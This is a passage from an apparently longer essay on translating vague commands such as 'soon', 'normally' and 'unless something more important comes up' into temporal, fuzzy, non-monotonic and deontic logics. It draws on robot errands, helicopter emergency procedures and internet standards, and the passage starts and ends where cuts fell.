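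Their logic adds discounting functions to LTL. A discounting function η assigns to each delay i a number η(i) between 0 and 1, which keeps falling as i grows and approaches 0. The discounted version of "eventually" then has the value

value of F_η φ = the maximum, over all delays i ≥ 0, of η(i) × (value of φ after i steps)

If no single delay gives the maximum, the value is the limit that the products approach. If φ is simply true or false, F_η φ has the value η(i) for the first step i at which φ is true. Two of the simplest discounting functions are λ^i, for some λ between 0 and 1, and 1/(i + 1). With one-hour steps, they give the shelf the following scores.

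| Shelf painted after | η(i) = 0.95^i | η(i) = 1/(i + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 15 hours | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 96 hours | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Neither function ever reaches zero, so a robot that maximises F_η painted still has a reason to paint after a burst pipe closes the kitchen for four days. It scores higher by painting on the fifth day than on the sixth, and higher on the sixth than never. With three fixed deadlines, the same closure removed the robot's reason to paint.

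An engineer who wants a guarantee has to add a threshold, which amounts to setting a deadline again. If he requires a value of at least 0.5 under the first function, the robot passes if it finishes within 13 hours and fails at 14, so the requirement is the same as F[0,13] painted. The robot can still use the graded values to compare plans, but anyone deciding whether it complied has to give a yes or no answer.

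The threshold also makes the logic manageable for a computer. A formula can have infinitely many values, so an algorithm cannot try them all. But once η(i) has fallen below the threshold, nothing that happens later can lift the product above it, so the algorithm only has to follow a limited part of each wait. Almagor and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a system's worst run reaches a given threshold. With exponential discounting, the problem is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. They leave open how to compute a system's exact value, though repeated tests with different thresholds can approximate it to any desired precision.

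This result no longer holds if the logic can also take averages. A commander might well want an average, for example to give half the marks for how soon the helper paints and half for how well. Almagor and colleagues show that adding an average operator makes the threshold problem undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every system and formula.

The proof uses discounting to count. A formula can give a block of i identical symbols the value η(i) and a later block of j symbols the value η(j). Averaging η(i) with 1 − η(j), averaging the other way round, and taking the smaller result gives

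1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)| / 2

This equals 1/2 only if i = j, because η never takes the same value twice. The formula can therefore test whether two counts of any size are equal, which is enough to describe the run of a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts.

Multiplying a formula's value by a constant does not make the logic undecidable, and neither does giving atomic propositions degrees. Discounted LTL can therefore score a result by multiplying its quality by a factor for its delay. The undecidability matters less when a robot is choosing between two plans, because it can calculate both averages directly, than when an engineer wants a proof about every run of a system.

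### "Soon" as a fuzzy operator

Fuzzy logic treats values between 0 and 1 as degrees of truth. In *Fuzzy Time in Linear Temporal Logic*, Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini use an example to distinguish these degrees from probabilities. "There will be a power outage tomorrow" may have a probability of 3.8%, but by the end of tomorrow it is either true or false. "The number of outages tomorrow will be low" can remain partly true even after someone has counted them, because "low" has no sharp limit.

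The same distinction separates fuzzy logic from the earlier method, which gives each of several deadlines a probability and so assumes the commander meant one of them. Fuzzy logic does not require him to have had a deadline in mind, and finishing after 15 hours is "soon" to some degree.

Earlier fuzzy versions of LTL gave degrees to atomic propositions but left time as it was. They could handle "the kitchen is fairly clean tomorrow" but not "the kitchen will soon be clean". Frigeri and colleagues add an operator called Soon, with this definition:

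v(Soon φ, i) = ⊕ of v(φ, j) · η(j − i − 1), for j from i + 1 to i + n

Here v(φ, j) is the degree to which φ is true at instant j, and ⊕ is a fuzzy version of "or", in the simplest case the maximum. The penalty function η starts at 1, falls with each further instant, and reaches 0 at n. There is no penalty at the next instant, i + 1, because η(0) = 1. At the third instant, i + 3, the factor is η(2), and from i + n + 1 onwards an event no longer counts as "soon".

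Suppose a helicopter has developed a fault and its pilot must land soon. He can reach a rough field at the next instant or an airport at the third instant. The field is suitable for landing to degree 0.5 and the airport to degree 1. Each plan includes one landing, so its score is the suitability of the site times the penalty factor.

| Penalty factors for the first three instants | Field | Airport |
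|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

Under the first curve he goes to the field, and under the second to the airport. The choice switches at η(2) = 0.5. The word "soon" doesn't determine which curve to use, so somebody has to choose one. They also have to decide how long an instant lasts, how rough a field has to be to count as 0.5, and which version of "or" to use.

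The last of these can change the decision. Suppose a pilot lands in the field, takes off again and lands at the airport. If "or" picks the larger value, this plan scores 0.5 with the first curve, no better than staying in the field. Another standard version, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the values and caps the sum at 1. The double landing then scores 0.9 and beats both sensible plans.

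"And" raises similar problems. If a landing is soon to degree 0.5, the version that takes the smaller value makes "it is soon and it is not soon" half true. The Łukasiewicz version makes this contradiction entirely false, but it also makes "it is soon and it is soon" entirely false. Frigeri and colleagues find a use for that behaviour in a vending machine, where "a 20-cent coin and a 20-cent coin" should mean 40 cents, but it is odd when a commander is just repeating himself. Tabuada and Neider also criticize an earlier paper by Almagor and colleagues for taking the smaller value for "and" without asking whether this suited the idea of quality.

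Frigeri and colleagues also provide an operator for deadlines with a grace period. In their example, people must send in their availability for a meeting within five days. If someone replies on the fifth day, the requirement is fully true. If they reply on the sixth, it is true to degree η(1), and on the seventh, to degree η(2). The requirement therefore no longer fails abruptly at the deadline, but the commander still has to specify both the five days and the function η.

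They call their semantics "arbitrary" and acknowledge that many variants are possible. They defend it as reasonable because its operators relate to one another as expected. For instance, Soon φ is never less true than "φ at the next instant". But both curves in the table pass that test, so the test doesn't determine where the pilot should land.

### One sharp line or a whole curve

Philosophers have long objected that degrees of truth make vague words more precise, when the problem with a sharp cutoff was already too much precision. It seems wrong to say that "soon" ends at exactly 24 hours, but it seems no better to say that a delay of 15 hours is soon to degree 0.46 and not 0.47. A curve needs a number that nobody can justify for every delay, instead of just one for the deadline. The fuzzy operator also keeps a sharp line, at the instant where η reaches zero and an event stops being soon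 to any degree. Discounted LTL has no such line, but its values are just as exact.

The sizes of the numbers matter once a machine has to trade delay against something else. A common reply is that the numbers are a modelling device and only their order matters. That is true when the options differ only in delay, since any falling curve ranks two hours ahead of 15. It is not true for the pilot, because earlier is better and the airport is the better site under both curves in his example, yet the two curves give opposite answers.

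Another reply is to allow a family of curves instead of a single correct one. Suppose η(2) lies between 0.4 and 0.8 on every acceptable curve. An airport at the third instant then ranks above a field of suitability 0.3 and below a field of suitability 0.9 on all of them. Its ranking against the field at 0.5 depends on the curve, which is arguably an accurate description of a borderline case. But the pilot still has to choose where to land, and the limits of 0.4 and 0.8 are exact numbers that someone chose.

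The engineers' reply, that a curve can be useful without being exactly right, seems to me the best of these, though also the most modest. If η(2) should be 0.51 and the designer sets it to 0.49, the pilot goes to the wrong place, but he loses only 0.01 as measured by the correct curve. By contrast, a small error in a fixed deadline can turn full compliance into total failure. The engineers' defence covers only small errors, so it does not help a designer who cannot tell whether 0.4 or 0.8 is closer to what the commander wants.

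### Where the curve comes from

One answer is to ask the people the system serves. Pasquale and Spoletini, in *Monitoring Fuzzy Temporal Requirements for Service Compositions*, describe a tool that gives users a questionnaire and fits a curve, assumed to be a triangle or a trapezoid, to their answers. Their example is a live football streaming service. When the transmission rate drops too low, it should recover within about a minute, and the longer it takes, the lower the score.

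The same example shows how a sensible general preference can go wrong. One requirement treats interruptions as worse when they come earlier in the match. If the picture fails in the first half, the service may look for another provider, but in the last minutes it may switch to a written commentary to avoid the extra cost. Many viewers would accept that at 4–0, but if the score were level and a penalty were about to be taken, they would probably want the service to look for another provider. The curve cannot represent this difference because it depends only on when the interruption happens.

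*A fuzzy real-time temporal logic* (Mukherjee and Dasgupta, 2013) uses curves specific to each field of engineering, because descriptions of real-time systems often leave fuzzy notions of time "open to domain specific interpretations". This suits a control system whose engineers know how much delay it can tolerate. Almagor and colleagues mention another method, in which a program computes weights from sample runs that someone has already scored.

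A designer could also infer the curve from the commander's choices, but each choice reveals only a little. If the commander prefers the airport in the example, the designer learns that η(2) is above 0.5, assuming that 0.5 was the right figure for the field, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. Asking about better and worse fields would narrow the range, but the answers apply only to the fault the commander had in mind. A pilot with a broken headset can safely wait far longer than one with a failing gearbox, so the designer needs a separate curve for each fault, or a rule that produces one.

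### What "practical" adds to "soon"

Aviation uses the phrase "as soon as practical" in emergency instructions, where a wrong reading can kill people. *Emergency Procedures* (2020), a chapter of Robinson's handbook for the R44 helicopter, defines "land immediately" as landing on the nearest clear area where a safe normal landing is possible. For "land as soon as practical", the landing site is "at pilot's discretion based on nature of problem and available landing areas", though the chapter does not recommend flying beyond the nearest airport.

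The definition lists what the pilot should consider and recommends a rough outer limit, but it gives no number of minutes and no curve. It leaves the rest to the pilot. INCOSE's guide would reject this as an escape clause that leaves the customer's decision to someone else. But a pilot who is in the helicopter, can see the ground, and wants to land safely is well placed to decide.

The manufacturer makes some decisions in advance by sorting the faults. A failed headset, a hydraulic failure or an alternator light that stays on calls for landing as soon as practical. An electrical fire or a confirmed loss of oil pressure calls for landing immediately. A warning light for metal particles in a gearbox can call for either. If the light is the only sign of trouble, the pilot should land as soon as practical, but if he also notices noise, vibration or a rise in temperature, he should land immediately.

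If the clutch light comes on in flight and does not go out within 10 seconds, the pilot should pull a circuit breaker and land as soon as practical. STL can easily express the condition as G[0,10] clutch_light, but the response is harder to express because "practical" concerns the drawbacks of a landing as well as its timing. In the fuzzy formula, the single number for suitability covers all these drawbacks, including damage to the skids, danger to people on the ground, and the trouble of getting a mechanic to a remote field. A later section discusses soft constraints, which address how to weigh such separate goals against each other.

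Even once the penalty for delay is settled, multiplying suitability by it assumes that delay is equally harmful wherever the helicopter is, because the function η counts instants regardless of the terrain below. Three minutes over open fields are much safer than three over forest, because if the engine fails over the fields, the pilot can glide down almost anywhere.

For some faults, engineers could derive the penalty from data. If a damaged gearbox has a fixed chance of failing in each minute, the chance that it is still working falls exponentially, as in the discounting function λ^i. The curve would then be based on failure rates rather than on intuitions about the word "soon". It would also show that the example's value of 0.5 for the rough field is dangerously low, even though it may sound reasonable in conversation. If 1 stands for a safe landing at the airport and 0 for a crash, the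 formula favors the airport even when the gearbox has a 49% chance of failing and causing a crash on the way. No reasonable pilot would accept that risk to avoid a bumpy landing. On this scale the field should be rated at perhaps 0.99, so that the airport is the better choice only if the risk is below 1%.

Leaving the phrase undefined is also risky. Transport Canada's *Standardization of Terminology Related to Aircraft Emergency Procedures*, a circular to aircraft operators, warns that some flight manuals use "possible", "practical", "practicable", "suitable" and "adequate" without defining them. In its example, an engine has low oil pressure, and the instructions "land as soon as possible" and "land as soon as practical" may lead crews to respond in entirely different ways, perhaps wrongly. It advises operators to find out how their crews interpret these words and to develop a consistent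 use of them, consulting the manufacturers where necessary.

Robinson's definitions partly address this concern. The R44 handbook says to land immediately after a confirmed loss of oil pressure, so the pilot does not have to guess how urgent the fault is. If a headset fails, two competent pilots may still choose different landing sites, and the handbook allows both choices.

The pilot's discretion also covers situations the handbook does not mention. If the nearest airport is under water, a pilot with a failed headset flies on to the next one, although the handbook does not recommend going past the nearest. He does so because he knows the recommendation is meant to get him onto safe ground without needless delay. A program that scores landing sites would make the same choice only if its measure of suitability took flooding into account. If its designers had given every airport a suitability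 of 1, it would choose the flooded one because it was closer.

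## "Normally" and "unless": defaults and exceptions

The R44 handbook's advice not to fly beyond the nearest airport is a default, a rule that holds unless something defeats it, such as a flood at the airport. Ordinary instructions are full of defaults, even when the commander doesn't say "normally" or "unless", and he often thinks of an exception only after giving the order. Temporal logic can easily express an exception that he states at the start, but one that he adds later causes trouble because of a property that LTL shares with standard mathematical logic.

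### Why an added formula cannot cancel an earlier one

Baral and Zhao (2008), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, describe an office errand in which John asks a robot to bring him coffee. He then remembers that the coffee machine was broken the day before, and tells the robot that tea will do if the machine is still broken. A colleague calls to say that he has ordered a new machine, so John calls the robot again and tells it to bring coffee after all if the new machine is already there.

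The first order becomes

F(coffee ∧ F back)

so at some step the robot must have coffee, and at that step or later it must be back. Suppose that a translator deals with John's second message by adding a formula to the first:

F(coffee ∧ F back) ∧ (broken → F(tea ∧ F back))

John wanted to relax his order, but the addition has made it stricter. If the machine is broken, the robot now has to get both drinks, and if it cannot find coffee elsewhere, no plan satisfies the formula.

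The same thing happens with any addition, because LTL is monotonic. If a formula f₁ entails f₂, then f₁ ∧ f₃ also entails f₂, whatever f₃ is. A conjunction is true only if all its parts are true, so a new part can rule out plans but never readmit one. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains the same property in terms of proofs. Each step of a proof is a premise or an axiom, or follows from earlier steps, so adding premises leaves the proof valid.

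The translator can delete the old formula and write a new one, but Baral and Zhao object that this takes time, which matters in a rescue where information arrives gradually and the supervisor keeps changing his orders. The robot may also have begun to act on the old formula. Baral and Zhao want a language that is "elaboration tolerant", McCarthy's term for one in which people can change what they have said by adding to it.

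### Default logic and circumscription

Logicians first developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, for beliefs rather than commands. In a tutorial, Antoniou (1999) gives the example of an emergency doctor who may have to begin treatment on an assumption about the illness because there is no time for extensive tests. Later tests may change the diagnosis.

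Antoniou's tutorial is about default logic, which Ray Reiter published in 1980. It adds rules of the form

α : β / γ

A program may conclude γ if it knows α and if β is consistent with everything else it accepts. For a coffee machine x, a rule could be

machine(x) : works(x) / works(x)

A robot that knows only that there is a machine in the kitchen concludes that the machine works. If it then learns that the machine is broken, works(x) is no longer consistent with what it knows, so the robot drops the conclusion without anyone having to edit the rule.

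Default rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule lets the robot conclude that a machine with a red light does not work, if this is consistent with what it knows. If the kitchen machine has a red light, applying either rule blocks the other, so the robot's conclusion depends on which rule it applies first. Most people would conclude that the machine does not work, but somebody has to tell the robot to prefer the second rule, for instance by adding "no red light" to the β of the first.

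McCarthy's method, circumscription, adds an assumption about the whole situation instead of new rules of inference. A later version, in McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, works by minimizing abnormality. The rule about machines becomes

machine(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → works(x)

and the program considers only the interpretations of its facts in which as few things as possible are abnormal. If it has no evidence of a fault, it takes every machine to be normal and so to work.

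Suppose one machine is in the kitchen and another is in the lobby, and the robot learns that at least one is out of order. In the interpretations with the least abnormality, only one machine is faulty, though which one varies. The robot therefore concludes that exactly one machine works. This is a sensible guess if machines break down independently, but not if there has been a power cut. The designer can add a fact about power cuts, but only if he thinks of that possibility.

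### Exceptions to orders

Baral and Zhao applied these ideas to temporal logic. Their first attempt was N-LTL, described in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* (2007). It lets a commander label part of a formula and later add alternatives under that label.

Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, gives the example of a professor who wants a photocopy and a cup of coffee. He writes

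F([r]coffee ∧ copy ∧ F office)

When he finds that the coffee has sold out, he adds tea under the label r, and the order becomes F((coffee ∨ tea) ∧ copy ∧ F office). If he had used double brackets, rcoffee, tea would have replaced coffee instead of being added as an alternative.

The professor has to choose between single and double brackets before he knows what the exception will be. He also has to guess which part of the order will need an exception. He labelled the coffee but not the copy, so if the photocopier jams, he cannot relax the copy requirement by adding a rule.

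Baral and Zhao's second language, ER-LTL, removes the choice between brackets. ER stands for "exceptions and revisions". An order is a set of rules of the form

⟨h : [r](f₁ ⇝ f₂)⟩

The part in round brackets means that normally, if f₁ is true, f₂ should be true as well. Exceptions to this rule attach to the label r, so any rule that begins with r is an exception to it. The head h shows which rule this one modifies. If this rule is part of the original order, its head is the special symbol g.

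They illustrate the rules with birds, a stock example in the field. Here ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true.

- ⟨g : [r₁](bird ⇝ fly)⟩
- ⟨r₁ : [r₂](penguin ⇝ ¬fly)⟩
- ⟨r₁ : [r₃](wounded ⇝ ⊤)⟩
- ⟨r₂ : [r₄](flying_penguin ⇝ fly)⟩

The penguin rule is a strong exception, because it reverses the original requirement. The rule for wounded birds is a weak exception, because it only cancels the requirement, so a wounded bird may fly or not. The last rule is an exception to an exception.

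A program can translate such a set of rules into LTL. It takes a rule l₀ ⇝ f₀ with exceptions l₁ ⇝ f₁ up to lₖ ⇝ fₖ, and replaces it with

(l₀ ∧ ¬l₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬lₖ → f₀) ∧ (l₀ ∧ l₁ → f₁) ∧ … ∧ (l₀ ∧ lₖ → fₖ)

The original requirement now applies only where no exception does, and each exception brings its own requirement. The program starts with exceptions that have no exceptions of their own and works back to the rules with head g. For the birds, it produces

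(bird ∧ ¬penguin ∧ ¬wounded → fly) ∧ (bird ∧ penguin ∧ ¬flying_penguin → ¬fly) ∧ (bird ∧ penguin ∧ flying_penguin → fly)

Under this formula, a wounded flying penguin has to fly, which the four rules hardly suggest. The exception for wounded birds cancels only the first requirement, and the last part of the formula does not mention wounds. To excuse every wounded bird, a user has to attach the same exception again under r₄. The user therefore has to consider how the exceptions combine as well as list them.

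### The errand in ER-LTL

John's first order has no condition, so its f₁ is ⊤:

1. ⟨g : [r₀](⊤ ⇝ F(coffee ∧ F back))⟩

For his second message, Baral and Zhao add two rules:

2. ⟨r₀ : [r₁](⊤ ⇝ F([r₂](⊤ ⇝ coffee) ∧ F back))⟩
3. ⟨r₂ : [r₃](broken ⇝ tea)⟩

Rule 2 repeats the order but gives the coffee a label of its own, r₂. Rule 3 uses this label to make tea the exception. The message about the new machine needs only one more rule:

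4. ⟨r₃ : [r₄](new_machine ⇝ coffee)⟩

The translation starts with rule 4, which is an exception to rule 3. Rule 3 splits into two cases, both still exceptions to r₂:

- broken ∧ ¬new_machine ⇝ tea
- broken ∧ new_machine ⇝ coffee

Next comes the labelled coffee in rule 2. Neither exception applies if the old machine works, so this part becomes

(¬broken → coffee) ∧ (broken ∧ ¬new_machine → tea) ∧ (broken ∧ new_machine → coffee)

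The first and last parts both require coffee, and together they cover every case except a broken machine with no replacement. The whole expression therefore simplifies to

(broken ∧ ¬new_machine → tea) ∧ (¬(broken ∧ ¬new_machine) → coffee)

Finally, rule 2 is an exception to rule 1 with the condition ⊤, so it always applies. Rule 1 survives only under the condition ⊤ ∧ ¬⊤, which is never true, and has no further effect. The complete order is

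F( (broken ∧ ¬new_machine → tea) ∧ (¬(broken ∧ ¬new_machine) → coffee) ∧ F back )

Baral and Zhao stress that John did not have to retract or change his first order. This is true of the notation, but rule 2 repeats that order in full and cancels the original, which is close to what a translator does when he deletes a formula and writes another. The advantage appears in the next revision, when one short rule is enough. John then remembers that he takes sugar with his tea and wants the tea machine set to "very hot" first, and again he needs only one rule:

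⟨r₃ : [r₅](¬new_machine ⇝ (hot ∧ X(tea ∧ sugar)))⟩

### The same formulas, easier to revise

Baral and Zhao's first proposition is that every loop-free ER-LTL program translates into an ordinary LTL formula. "Loop-free" means that no label depends on itself, directly or through other labels. Every LTL formula also has an equivalent ER-LTL program. ER-LTL therefore cannot express any order that LTL cannot. If John had known everything at the start, he could have written the final LTL formula himself.

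ER-LTL adds a better way to build the formula. The commander writes one rule for each new thought, and a program works out how that rule affects the others. Zhao wrote such a program and a procedure for updating the rules after each step of the task, so that John can revise an order the robot has partly carried out.

John still has to supply every exception himself. He has to remember the broken machine, hear about the new one, and phone the robot. Fang and colleagues' system prompts the user about gaps it detects in a requirement, whereas ER-LTL only gives him a way to state exceptions.

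In a case John did not mention, the old machine works but the office has run out of coffee beans. The final formula makes an exception only for a broken machine, so it still requires the robot to bring coffee, and if there is none in the building, no plan satisfies it. A human assistant would bring tea, because John has already shown that he accepts tea when he cannot have coffee.

An engineer might define "broken" to cover any reason why the machine cannot make coffee. This handles the case by moving the difficulty into the atom, as with "mess" in the first section. The definition also fails when the new machine has arrived but is still in its box, because new_machine is then true and the formula requires coffee even if neither machine can make any.

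The formula has other gaps besides missing exceptions. F(coffee ∧ F back) requires the robot to have coffee and later to be back, but not to still have the coffee when it gets back, so it could spill the cup on the way. And if the tea is closer than the coffee, the robot could satisfy the full formula by breaking the coffee machine and fetching tea. John offered tea in case the machine happened to be broken, but the formula doesn't distinguish that from a breakdown the robot causes.

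ER-LTL also has no way to rank exceptions. Suppose John adds that if the dean is visiting, the robot should bring coffee and no tea. If the machine is broken during her visit, the translation both requires and forbids tea. *Non-monotonic Temporal Goals* (Gonçalves, Knorr and colleagues, 2013) presents a framework that can handle conflicting goals by generating alternatives, but someone still has to decide which is better. The next section covers logics that rank conflicting duties.

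### Can anyone list all the exceptions?

John's formula failed on the beans because he forgot them. A more careful commander might have remembered, but McCarthy and the philosopher John Searle give reasons to think that no amount of care would be enough.

McCarthy called his version the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can add more conditions, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy imagines giving someone the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The solver suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that bridges are excluded, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the solution, he objects that the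 boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

Searle's argument concerns what an order means rather than whether an action will succeed. He began it in *Literal meaning* (1978) and later gave the example of a restaurant customer who says, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." The customer assumes that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house, stuff it into his pockets, or bring the steak encased in concrete. He says none of this, but a waiter who brought the steak in concrete would not have carried out the order.

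Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, takes Searle's examples to show that every utterance has an indefinite number of such background assumptions, and that if they change, so does what counts as obeying. "Cut the grass" normally means mowing it, but on a farm that sells turf in strips it could mean slicing it. Nobody can put the assumptions into the sentence without relying on new ones to interpret the added words.

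The last point is a problem for any list of exceptions. If the customer adds "and not in concrete", the waiter still has to understand that plaster is no better. Lieber made the same point about the soup meat. Under this argument, anyone can still state any particular assumption. John can add a rule about beans whenever he thinks of it, but he cannot complete the list.

Searle held that thoughts depend on background assumptions in the same way as sentences, but Recanati disagrees. He argues that a sentence can keep its meaning when the conditions for obeying it change, but an order becomes a different order. An order to slice the grass is different from an order to mow it, even if the commander uses the same words for both. On this view, the commander's intent can be definite where his sentence is not, which gives a machine a good reason to find out what he had in mind. It is less clear how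 this helps with the beans, since John had nothing in mind about them.

The best reply to McCarthy and Searle is that a finite theory of what is normal could generate the exceptions, so people do not need a list of them. In the same way, a few axioms generate infinitely many facts about numbers. The rule "Food should arrive in a form that the customer can eat" excludes concrete, plaster, and many other things that nobody has thought of.

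McCarthy himself proposed something like this. His rule is that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. Taken literally, this is almost a tautology, but it becomes useful when the program also has general knowledge about what can prevent an action. In his example with toy blocks, moving one block onto another succeeds unless something prevents it, and separate statements list the obstacles, such as another block on top or too much weight. The program then assumes that there are no obstacles except those that follow from its facts. A designer can add a statement about a new kind of obstacle without changing the main rule.

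The theory can consist of defaults, so it is not refuted by the exceptions that a follower of Searle will raise, such as restaurants that serve raw meat for customers to cook at the table or sell frozen meals to take home. It does not have to be complete either, since waiters manage without a complete theory of meals. Searle's argument rules out a specification that leaves nothing to interpretation, but not one that works well enough in a particular restaurant.

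The more practical weakness is that gaps in the theory go undetected. If the theory contains nothing about leaks, the program concludes that no leak prevents the crossing, just as it would if someone had inspected the boat and found none. McCarthy wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in a puzzle but is a rule of conjecture in life, and that its conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. He suggested that a cautious program might look for further facts before carrying out its plan. A robot could check for beans before it promises coffee, but only if its theory connects beans with coffee.

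### What usually happens and what the commander wants

"Birds normally fly" describes what most birds do, while "Normally, bring me coffee" describes what John wants. Zhao notes that non-monotonic reasoning about beliefs makes up for incomplete knowledge of the world, while in orders it arises because the person giving them does not know precisely what she wants. For this reason, N-LTL does not use the logic programming rule that treats a statement as false when a program fails to prove it.

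What usually happens can differ from what the speaker intends as the default. If the coffee machine is broken four days out of five, the errand usually ends with tea, but coffee is still the default in John's order. If the cups in the office kitchen are usually dirty, that doesn't mean John wants a dirty one. A robot that learned what is normal only by counting how often things happen would get both cases wrong.

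Frequency can still be evidence of what people want. Restaurants almost never serve steak in concrete, because customers do not want it and restaurants can easily avoid it. The evidence is much weaker where people put up with something they dislike or cannot control, such as a broken machine. (McCarthy did not equate "normal" with "probable" even for facts. He pointed out that people picture the river without a sea monster before they consider how likely one is.)

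The distinction also shows that a theory of the world can only partly help with John's errand. An ER-LTL exception has a condition and a consequence. The robot can use general knowledge about machines, beans and power cuts to work out the conditions under which it cannot get coffee, but not what to do then. It could bring tea, buy coffee from a café across the street, come back empty-handed, or wait for a delivery of beans. John told the robot that tea would do, but somebody in the next office might prefer to go without. To choose for John, the robot needs a theory of what he wants, or of what people like him usually want.

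### "SHOULD" in internet standards

Engineers who write internet standards have long used the word SHOULD for a default whose exceptions they do not list. *RFC Key Words* (Bradner, 1997), also known as RFC 2119, defines this and other key words for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD means that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item". Anyone writing software to the standard must understand the full implications and weigh them carefully before choosing a different course.

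In ER-LTL, a standard that says a program SHOULD do X would be an order with one weak exception:

⟨g : [r₁](⊤ ⇝ X_done)⟩ and ⟨r₁ : [r₂](valid_reason ⇝ ⊤)⟩

In RFC 2119, "SHOULD do X" translates into ¬valid_reason → X_done. The formula is short and complete, but whether it requires X depends on the atom valid_reason, which RFC 2119 leaves to the implementer. This makes SHOULD an escape clause of the kind INCOSE bans, but implementers of internet standards usually have little reason to abuse it because they want their software to work with everyone else's.

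Even so, the word has caused disputes. The mailing-list message *Re: Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174* recommends that authors list the exceptions they know about, with wording such as "MUST ... UNLESS", and use SHOULD when there are exceptions they do not know. Guidance from the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which oversees the standards, treats SHOULD as a choice for the reader and advises authors to explain what goes wrong if the reader does not follow the recommendation (IESG, 2025). The explanation gives the reader part of the author's intent, which he can apply to a case the author did not foresee. If John had told the robot that he wanted coffee to stay awake in a meeting, it could have worked out that strong tea was better than decaffeinated coffee.

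In a 2025 draft, the engineer Martin Thomson advised authors to avoid SHOULD altogether in protocol specifications. In February 2026 a reviewer applied the new guidance to a document about HTTP, the protocol web browsers use to fetch pages, and objected that SHOULD could not be used there on its own. Thomson replied that its use was unfortunate but resulted from the environment in which the protocol has to work, and that HTTP was full of such cases for the same reasons.

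RFC 2119 leaves the judgement to a person, who usually makes it long before the circumstances arise, by deciding which reasons are valid and writing them into the program as ordinary conditions. The program then applies that list of exceptions, and if a case arises that the person did not think of, the program is in the same position as John's robot without the beans.

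## "Unless something more important comes up": conflicting duties and how they are ranked

When the dean visits and the coffee machine is broken, John's robot must both bring tea and not bring tea. The helper in the kitchen faces a similar conflict when the neighbour locks himself out, but her commander has at least told her to stop for anything more important than the shelf. A machine can follow that instruction only if its language allows duties to conflict and somebody has ranked them.

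### Duties in ideal worlds

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known version, standard deontic logic, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O paint means "it ought to be that she paints". Each possible world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everybody does what they ought to do, and Oφ is true in a world if φ is true in all of its ideal worlds. An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

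Two of the axioms matter here:

- K: if O(φ → ψ) and Oφ are true, so is Oψ.
- D: Oφ and O¬φ are never both true.

Axiom D in effect assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, since no world contains both φ and ¬φ. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, the axiom rules out explicit moral dilemmas. If the helper ought to paint and ought to help the neighbour, and she can't do both, then no possible world is ideal and the description is inconsistent. Dropping the axiom makes things worse, because if there are no ideal worlds, every φ is trivially true in all of them. She then ought to do everything, including harmful things such as burning the kitchen down.

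### The spilt paint

Standard deontic logic also has trouble with a single duty once somebody has broken it. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a story about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't. In a household version, which takes four sentences, the mop is in another flat and is a nuisance to fetch.

1. The helper ought not to spill the paint: O¬spill
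2. It ought to be that if she does not spill it, she does not fetch the mop: O(¬spill → ¬mop)
3. If she spills it, she ought to fetch the mop: spill → O mop
4. She spills it: spill

Nobody would find these sentences contradictory. But by axiom K, sentences 1 and 2 imply O¬mop, and sentences 3 and 4 imply O mop, which axiom D does not allow together.

The second and third sentences have different forms, so a logician might try to make them match. Rewriting the third as O(spill → mop) removes the contradiction, but the new formula already follows from the first sentence. Nobody spills anything in an ideal world, so "if she spills, she fetches the mop" is true there, and so is "if she spills, she goes to bed". Rewriting the second as ¬spill → O¬mop also removes the contradiction, but that formula already follows from the fact that she has spilt the paint. The four sentences are therefore either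 inconsistent or partly redundant, although each seems to add something.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as an obligation in force only if another has been violated. Ideal worlds don't show what to do after a spill, because no spills occur in them. LTL has the same weakness. If the helper's order is G ¬spill ∧ G(spill → F mop), the first spill makes the whole formula false, and it stays false whether or not she mops.

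One remedy is to rank all the worlds instead of only picking out the best. O(mop | spill) then means the helper fetches the mop in the best of the worlds where there is a spill. Suppose that in the best worlds there is no spill and she doesn't fetch the mop, and that among worlds with a spill, those where she fetches the mop rank above those where she doesn't. All her duties are now consistent. But somebody has to compare worlds in which things have already gone wrong, and the commander's order doesn't mention any of them.

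### Duties that give way

The British moral philosopher W. D. Ross gave an account of conflicting duties in 1930 that fits the helper's case better. On his account, her promise to paint the shelf creates a prima facie duty, which is her actual duty unless a weightier one opposes it. Ross listed several kinds of prima facie duty, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. An outweighed duty still counts, so if she leaves the shelf to look after an injured child, she owes the commander an explanation and should probably finish the job later.

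Ross gave no general ranking of duties. He thought people have to judge in each case which duty is more pressing, so his theory leaves "more important" as open as the commander did.

The philosopher John Horty turned this picture into a logic in his book *Reasons as Defaults*, using the default rules that Reiter devised for beliefs. In Horty's theory a reason is the premise of a default, and defaults have priorities. The helper could have three:

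- δ₁: asked → paint
- δ₂: child_fallen → attend
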